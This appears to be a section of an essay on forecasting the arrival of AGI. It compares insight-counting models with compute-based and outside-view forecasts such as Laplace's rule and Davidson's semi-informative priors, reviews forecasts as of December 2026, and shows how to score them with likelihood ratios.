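If a couple of insights supply most of the gains, AGI might depend on one more discovery of that size. In the 2025 essay *A Bear Case*, Thane Ruthenis predicts that no known way of improving LLMs will lead to AGI. Ruthenis expects someone to find a different approach, which could be a slight change to the LLM design or something completely new. The essay suggests that few such insights remain and gives a rough guess of five to 15 years.

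In the discussion that followed, Ruthenis argued that inventors don't reach a new kind of machine by making small improvements to the old one. Nobody invented the aeroplane by gradually improving carriages, or the nuclear bomb by adjusting TNT. Evolution can turn one animal into a very different one in small steps because the animals in between can survive. Technology often has no such path, and the successful design comes from a line of work that few people were following.

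A critic replied that progress can be smooth without a path of this kind, as long as there are many separate things to improve. The critic's example was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had made training 15 times as fast through 21 innovations, or about 14% per innovation, improving almost every part of the system from the attention mechanism to the low-level code.

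The contest's target has stayed the same. A model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million connections, has to reach a fixed error on web text using eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives the early times in the table below, and *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) gives the latest two.

| Date | Training time | Speed-up since the start |
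|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 45 minutes | |
| January 2025 | 3 minutes | 15-fold |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 19-fold |
| Before 28 October 2026 | 39.9 seconds | 68-fold |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | 403-fold |

After the first 15-fold gain, progress stopped for about six months and then resumed, though one reader had thought the contest had reached its limit. The later gains support the critic less than the first 21 innovations did. Brunborg lists 29 entries that together cut the time from about 214 seconds to 132, after allowing for a change in how the organisers measured it. The median entry cut the time by 1.2%, and all 29 combined made training 1.7 times as fast. Brunborg's own entry then made it six times as fast in one step, which would take about 150 median entries to match.

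The new entry gives the network hints based on n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive words or parts of words. Researchers used n-grams to predict text long before neural networks became the standard method. The hints probably help a small, briefly trained network much more than a large one, which has time to learn common phrases without them. A historian might therefore leave this entry off a list of AI insights, even though it is the largest single improvement since 2025.

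Other ideas from the contest have transferred well. Muon, a training method that first appeared there, later helped train the large model Kimi K2. But in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, written before Brunborg's entry, Hans Gundlach found no innovation in the contest that clearly became more valuable at larger scale. Gundlach estimated that progress was about 1.6-fold a year with the data and network size held fixed, which is close to what the earlier experiments imply for computing budgets of that size.

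The contest can't settle the dispute with Ruthenis, because its rules reward only faster training of one small text predictor, so an entirely different kind of AI couldn't win. Developments in mathematics challenge *A Bear Case* more directly, since it allowed that its other predictions might fail if AI solved mathematics. AI hasn't solved all of mathematics, but Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, is a large step in that direction.

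### What happens to a count when insights are unequal

Ten insights that each improve performance 1.3-fold together improve it about 14-fold (1.3^10). It would take about 18 such insights to match a single 100-fold insight. But a simple count gives the ten small insights ten times the weight of the large one.

Differences in how much each insight improves performance can change a forecast even when insights arrive at a constant rate. Suppose AGI needs a 1,000-fold gain in performance and researchers find one insight a year. If each insight improves performance 1.3-fold, they need 27 years. If one of the first ten improves it 100-fold instead, they need only ten.

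Now suppose each new insight has a 5% chance of being worth a 100-fold gain and is otherwise worth a 1.3-fold gain. The chance of AGI within ten years is 40%, the median wait is 14 years, and there is a 26% chance that no large insight comes in time to shorten the wait from the full 27 years. The historical discovery rate is one a year in every case. The forecast requires knowing how often large insights occur, which can't be estimated reliably in a field that has had only two or three.

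Counting insights equally makes sense in one situation, when AGI needs every insight on a fixed list. A missing small insight then delays AGI as surely as a missing large one. Ruthenis's position has this form, since no number of minor improvements would make up for the missing approach.

More compute could have replaced the largest insight in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, at least for predicting text. Their estimate implies that in 2023 an LSTM could have matched an early Transformer with about 352 times as much compute. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, that is a delay of about four years. The delay would have been longer in practice, because an LSTM processes text one step at a time and can't make full use of modern chips. It is harder to say whether compute could replace an insight that gives AI an entirely new ability, such as continual learning.

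If insights can replace one another, a forecaster should weight each one by its effect. Since gains multiply, the sensible weight is a logarithm:

weighted count = log₁₀(gain from insight 1) + log₁₀(gain from insight 2) + …

An insight that gives a 1.3-fold gain gets a weight of 0.11, and one that gives a 100-fold gain gets a weight of 2. These weights require measuring every gain, usually by removing the insight from a modern system and seeing how much extra compute makes up for the loss. This works for a small change to a Transformer but not for backpropagation. Nobody could train the system without backpropagation, so its weight would be practically infinite.

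The weights also change with the computing budget. At the scales Gundlach and colleagues tested, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM gives it a weight of 0.9 or somewhat more. At 2023 budgets, even the early version gets about 2.5. A historian would have to choose one budget for the whole list or keep revising the weight of a discovery made in 2017. Entering the full 2.5 under 2017 would make the weighted count jump sharply that year, although the systems improved gradually as companies bought more chips.

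Adding up the weights would also overstate the total, because insights overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains from the changes they had tested, they got 21.7-fold, but the changes together gave only 7.9-fold. On the logarithmic scale, the sum is about 50% too high. In Patel and Han's figures, better text and better designs would have given a 44-fold saving if their gains were independent, but the reported joint gain of 1.57-fold a year comes to only about 15-fold over six years. Shapley values could divide the overlapping gains among the insights, but a full calculation for even 20 insights needs results for more than a million combinations.

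Finally, the forecaster needs to know how large a weighted count AGI requires, or how many more tenfold gains today's systems need to reach it. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated such a total. Anyone who trusts an estimate like this can track effective compute directly instead of listing insights.

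## How does the model compare with other forecasts, and how has it fared?

When Epoch AI reviewed the main forecasting methods in 2023, most of its staff trusted forecasts based on compute more than those based on counting discoveries. Eight people divided a total weight of 1 among five models, based on how likely they thought each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially right.

| Model | Chance by 2050 | Median | Average weight | Range of weights |
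|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (compute) | 47% | 2052 | 0.50 | 0.14–0.83 |
| Semi-informative priors | 11% | after 2100 | 0.28 | 0.08–0.50 |
| Phase transitions | 8% | after 2100 | 0.16 | 0.04–0.29 |
| Whole brain emulation | 25% | 2064 | 0.03 | 0–0.07 |
| Insight-based model | 8% | after 3000 | 0.03 | 0–0.15 |

Two of the eight gave the insight-based model no weight, and one person's weight of 0.15 made up more than half of its total. The model therefore hardly affected the combined forecast, a 27% chance of AGI or transformative AI by 2050, and leaving it out would have raised that figure by less than one percentage point. The choice between compute and the outside view mattered far more. Applying each person's weights to the chances in the table gives forecasts from 16% to 41%. The weights are eight colleagues' opinions, not a test of the model, and Epoch AI asked readers not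 to take them too literally.

The phase transitions model builds on Robin Hanson's work on past shifts to faster kinds of economic growth. It estimates how many more times the economy will double before the next shift. Epoch AI notes that a Pareto distribution gives much longer waits here than an exponential one, so this forecast also depends on the tail of the chosen distribution.

Epoch AI reviewed forecasts by people separately from the models. The median was 2039 on Metaculus in October 2022, 2043 for Samotsvety, and 2059 in a survey of AI researchers. All three were far earlier than the medians of the outside-view models. Epoch AI attributes these models' late dates to their heavy tails, which probably correspond to futures where AGI needs several unforeseen breakthroughs.

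### What biological anchors assumes about missing ideas

The biological anchors model, from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, extrapolates how much training compute somebody could afford and compares it with several estimates of how much AGI would require. These estimates run from about 10^24 operations, based on the computation in a human lifetime, to 10^52, based on the computation in all of evolution. The affordable amount grows as computation gets cheaper and companies spend more, while better algorithms reduce the amount required. The model accounts for missing ideas only through this steady improvement in algorithms, and assumes that once the compute is affordable, no undiscovered principle will delay AGI for long. The obvious objection is that AGI might depend on such a principle. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Alexander compares this to saying that the Wright brothers had to understand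 flight and couldn't just copy a bird's wingspan. He finds Cotra's replies convincing, but a forecaster who doesn't will want some estimate of the missing ideas. Companies have since trained models with well over 10^24 operations without producing AGI by most definitions, so the bottom of the range was too low.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The insight-based model most closely resembles Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors, which he set out in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. Davidson asks what someone should expect about the arrival of AGI if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and had learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and whether AGI existed yet.

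Laplace's rule of succession gives a first answer. Suppose each year of research has the same unknown chance p of producing AGI, and every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. The chance of n failures in a row is the average of (1 − p)^n over all those values, which is

1 ÷ (n + 1).

Long runs of failure are more likely if p is small, so each failure lowers the estimate of p. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success in the next year is

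1 ÷ (n + 2).

It starts at 1 in 2, falls to 1 in 12 after ten failures, and reaches 1 in 66 after the 64 failures up to 2020. The chance of 16 more failures, taking the run to the end of 2036, is

(64 + 1) ÷ (80 + 1) = 80%,

so the rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson thinks this is too high because the starting point is absurd. It implies that the researchers of 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten years. The second figure also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long each attempt lasts, and it rises to 99% if attempts last a month instead of a year.

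### What Davidson changes

Laplace's rule works as if, before 1956, someone had already seen one success and one failure. Davidson lets the forecaster choose other numbers for these imaginary results. If the chance of success on the first attempt is 1 in N, and the forecaster imagines v earlier successes, the chance after n real failures is

1 ÷ (N + n ÷ v).

With N = 2 and v = 1, this is Laplace's rule. Davidson's central choice is N = 300 and v = 1, or one imaginary success and 299 imaginary failures. Because the starting chance is already so low, the 64 real years without success reduce the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4%.

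The forecast depends more on the value of N than on anything else, and Davidson has only rough evidence for it. He looks at similar undertakings, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years. From this and other comparisons, which he calls fairly weak, he favours a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

Davidson also lets the forecaster measure attempts by effort instead of time. One version counts an attempt each time the total years of work by AI researchers grow by a fixed percentage, and another does the same for the compute used to develop the largest systems. Both were growing fast, so many attempts fit into the years to 2036. The central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4% with calendar years to 8% with researchers' work and 15% with compute. Davidson mixes the three, adds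 a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, and gets 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he finds plausible give between 1% and 18% by 2036.

Unlike the Median Group's straight line, the version based on researchers' work accounts for growing effort, and it does so without a list of discoveries.

### How the two models become the same formula

With a Pareto shape of 1, the Median Group's formula is the continuous form of Laplace's rule. To see this, divide each year into m short attempts. If T years have passed without AGI, the chance that it still hasn't arrived t years after the start is

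(mT + 1) ÷ (mt + 1).

As m grows, the added 1s have less effect and the ratio approaches T ÷ t. Subtracting it from 1 gives the Pareto formula with a shape of 1. For 2036, with a start in 1956, T ÷ t is 64 ÷ 80, which gives a 20% chance of AGI. The length of an attempt greatly affected the forecast for the first ten years, but it has almost no effect after 64 years of failure. Both models' forecasts therefore depend mainly on elapsed time.

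The shape parameter in the Pareto formula plays the same role as v, the number of imaginary successes, in Davidson's formula. After many failures, the Pareto formula gives a yearly chance close to the shape divided by the years elapsed, while Davidson's gives one close to v ÷ n. Davidson prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1, and argues that values outside a small range have odd consequences. The shape that best reproduces the Median Group's published forecast is only about 0.23.

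Davidson also gets low probabilities, but he does so by assuming from the start that the problem is hard. His 299 imaginary failures have the same effect as moving the start of research back to 1657. For 2020, the Pareto formula with a shape of 0.23 gives a yearly chance of 0.31%, and Davidson's calendar-year version gives 0.27%. Another century of failure would lower these to 0.13% and 0.22%. The two forecasts are nearly the same over the next few decades, but the median is about 3430 in the Pareto version and about 2383 in Davidson's.

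Davidson deliberately avoided judgments such as "X of Y key steps" completed, which the Median Group asks its users to make, but he tested models in which AGI requires several steps in order. In these models, the yearly chance of AGI was much lower at first, but after a few decades it came within a factor of two of the simpler model's. The sequential models didn't assume any number of completed steps, so they allowed for the possibility that only one was left. Dividing the problem into steps changes the forecast very little unless someone also knows how many remain.

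### Forecasts in December 2026

Most forecasts have moved much earlier since Epoch AI's review. One example is the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, which Matthew Barnett opened in 2020. The estimate was October 2033 in October 2025 and November 2030 by mid-2026, when the middle half of the distribution ran from March 2028 to October 2036. In December 2026, it is 15 April 2030. The expected wait has fallen from about 17 years to just over three in a little over four years.

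The Metaculus standard requires a system to pass several tests, including a Turing test, expert-level questions on any subject, programming problems and assembling a model from a kit. A system could pass them all and still be unable to do many people's jobs.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a more demanding target. AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In April and May 2026, respondents estimated the chance that a majority of the expert panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance and, if it happens, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, also gave it an 80% chance,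 with a date of 2047.

The experts' 50% chance of AGI by 2050 is conditional, and the condition has an 80% chance of being met, so the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. Their other conditional figures, 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065, become roughly 20% and 60%. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% somewhere in the late 2050s.

Wording can change survey answers even when the target barely changes. In a 2016 survey, researchers gave a median of 2061 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 for machines that could do every occupation. Alexander notes that the organiser, Katja Grace, regarded these as two ways of asking the same thing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that the median for the "every task" question moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

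The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows development much.

| Forecast | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
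| Metaculus, December 2026 | Passes a fixed set of tests | Median April 2030 |
| Researchers, 2023 survey | Does every task better and more cheaply than people | Median 2047 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Beats strong professionals in non-physical jobs | 80% before 2100; median 2050 if it happens |
| Pareto formula with shape 0.23, updated to 2026 | Has every necessary insight | 0.3% before 2028; 1.1% by 2030 |

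Definitions can't explain all the differences, because Lifland and colleagues have one of the hardest targets and the earliest date. They rely on inside-view evidence, especially METR's finding that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, so their forecast is sensitive to each new measurement. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported little further change. The METR finding came less than three months later. Even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given that result less than a 4% chance.

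The Pareto formula can't respond to evidence of this sort, because its only new input since 2018 is another eight years without AGI.

### How to score a 4% forecast

Suppose AGI arrives by 2030, under a definition that both forecasters accept. In Epoch AI's table the insight-based model gave this a 4% chance and Metaculus gave it 29%. To compare them, divide the probability one gave to what happened by the probability the other gave:

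likelihood ratio = 29% ÷ 4% ≈ 7.

If AGI arrives by 2030, someone who had trusted the two forecasts equally should favour Metaculus by about seven to one. If it doesn't, they should favour the insight-based model by only about 1.35 to one, because both forecasts gave that outcome a high probability (96% for the insight-based model and 71% for Metaculus). Offsetting one early arrival would take six or seven independent results of that strength.

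By the same arithmetic, the insight-based model would still have little weight even if no AGI arrived by 2100. If we treat Epoch AI's average weights as the probabilities that each of the five models is right, its weight would rise only from 0.03 to about 0.05, while the weight on biological anchors would fall from 0.50 to about 0.22. Most of the gain would go to semi-informative priors and phase transitions, which started with more weight and also gave AGI only about a 20% chance by 2100.

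The years since the review have changed this score little. Epoch AI's figures for Metaculus in 2022 gave a 10% chance of arrival by 2025, while the insight-based model's Pareto formula, with a shape of 0.23, gives about 2%. The Metaculus question is still open, so the likelihood ratio favours the insight-based model by about 1.1. Differing definitions could also make the comparison unreliable. Epoch AI put AGI and transformative AI in the same column, but a system could meet the Metaculus standard in 2029 without transforming the economy. The Metaculus forecast would then count as a success, while people argued about whether the insight-based model had failed.

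### What forecasters can grade before AGI arrives

Some forecasts include earlier milestones, which makes them easier to check. The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, included many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on those measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted. A preliminary update in July raised this figure to about 75%.

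Researchers' predictions about mathematics erred in the other direction. The median date for AI proving theorems good enough for top journals was 2066 in the 2016 survey and 2037 in the 2022 survey. In 2026 Live Science reported that OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and Understanding AI reported that Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30%. Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis are both Millennium Prize problems, so the outcome favours the first group's forecast by a factor of 2.7 (81% ÷ 30%).

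Early assessments of a forecast can also mislead. In January, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. In March, when a model had already reached about 12 hours, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast felt much too conservative. By November, METR's figure for the best public models was 27 hours, on a newer and harder set of tasks. Her original forecast now looks quite good, though the change of tasks makes the comparison rough.

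The insight-based model makes only one intermediate prediction, that researchers will keep finding insights at the same rate. At one insight a year, they should have found about eight between 2018 and 2026. If the rate had doubled, they would have found about 16, and a count that high would occur less than 1% of the time at the old rate. A reliable list of insights could therefore reveal a doubling, but nobody can yet make one for those years, because historians are slow to recognise insights and AI companies keep some of them secret. The model also doesn't predict what AI can do before the last insight arrives, so AI solving famous problems in mathematics is not evidence for or against it.

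### Was the count or the tail responsible for the low forecast?

Changing one assumption at a time and measuring how far the chance of AGI by 2030 moves shows which assumption made the published forecast so low. All the figures below start from 2018, and the first row is the reconstruction of the published forecast.

| Assumption | Chance by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Steady rate since 1945, shape 0.23 | 3.4% |
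| Line starts in 1961 instead, shape 0.23 | 4.3% |
| Discovery twice as fast after 2018, shape 0.23 | 6.3% |
| Discovery ten times as fast after 2018, shape 0.23 | 20% |
| Steady rate since 1945, shape 1 | 14% |
| Steady rate since 1945, shape 2 | 26% |

The gap between the model's forecast and Metaculus's 29% is mostly due to the heavy tail. Starting the line in 1961, as BenchCouncil's much longer list of achievements would suggest, barely changes the forecast. If only the rate changed, discovery would have had to become about 21 times as fast in 2018 and stay that fast for the model to match Metaculus. If only the shape parameter changed, a value of about 2.25 would be enough.

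An arrival by 2030 would therefore be strong evidence against a shape of 0.23, but weak evidence against a steady rate of discovery (a shape of 1). The likelihood ratio in favour of Metaculus is about 7 with a shape of 0.23, about 2 with a shape of 1, and close to 1 with a shape of 2.

The straight line is even compatible with today's early forecasts. Someone who used it in 2018 and guessed that researchers had already found 86% of the necessary insights would have forecast 2030, Metaculus's current median. The list of past discoveries gave no reason to prefer that guess to 5%, the median in the reconstructed forecast.
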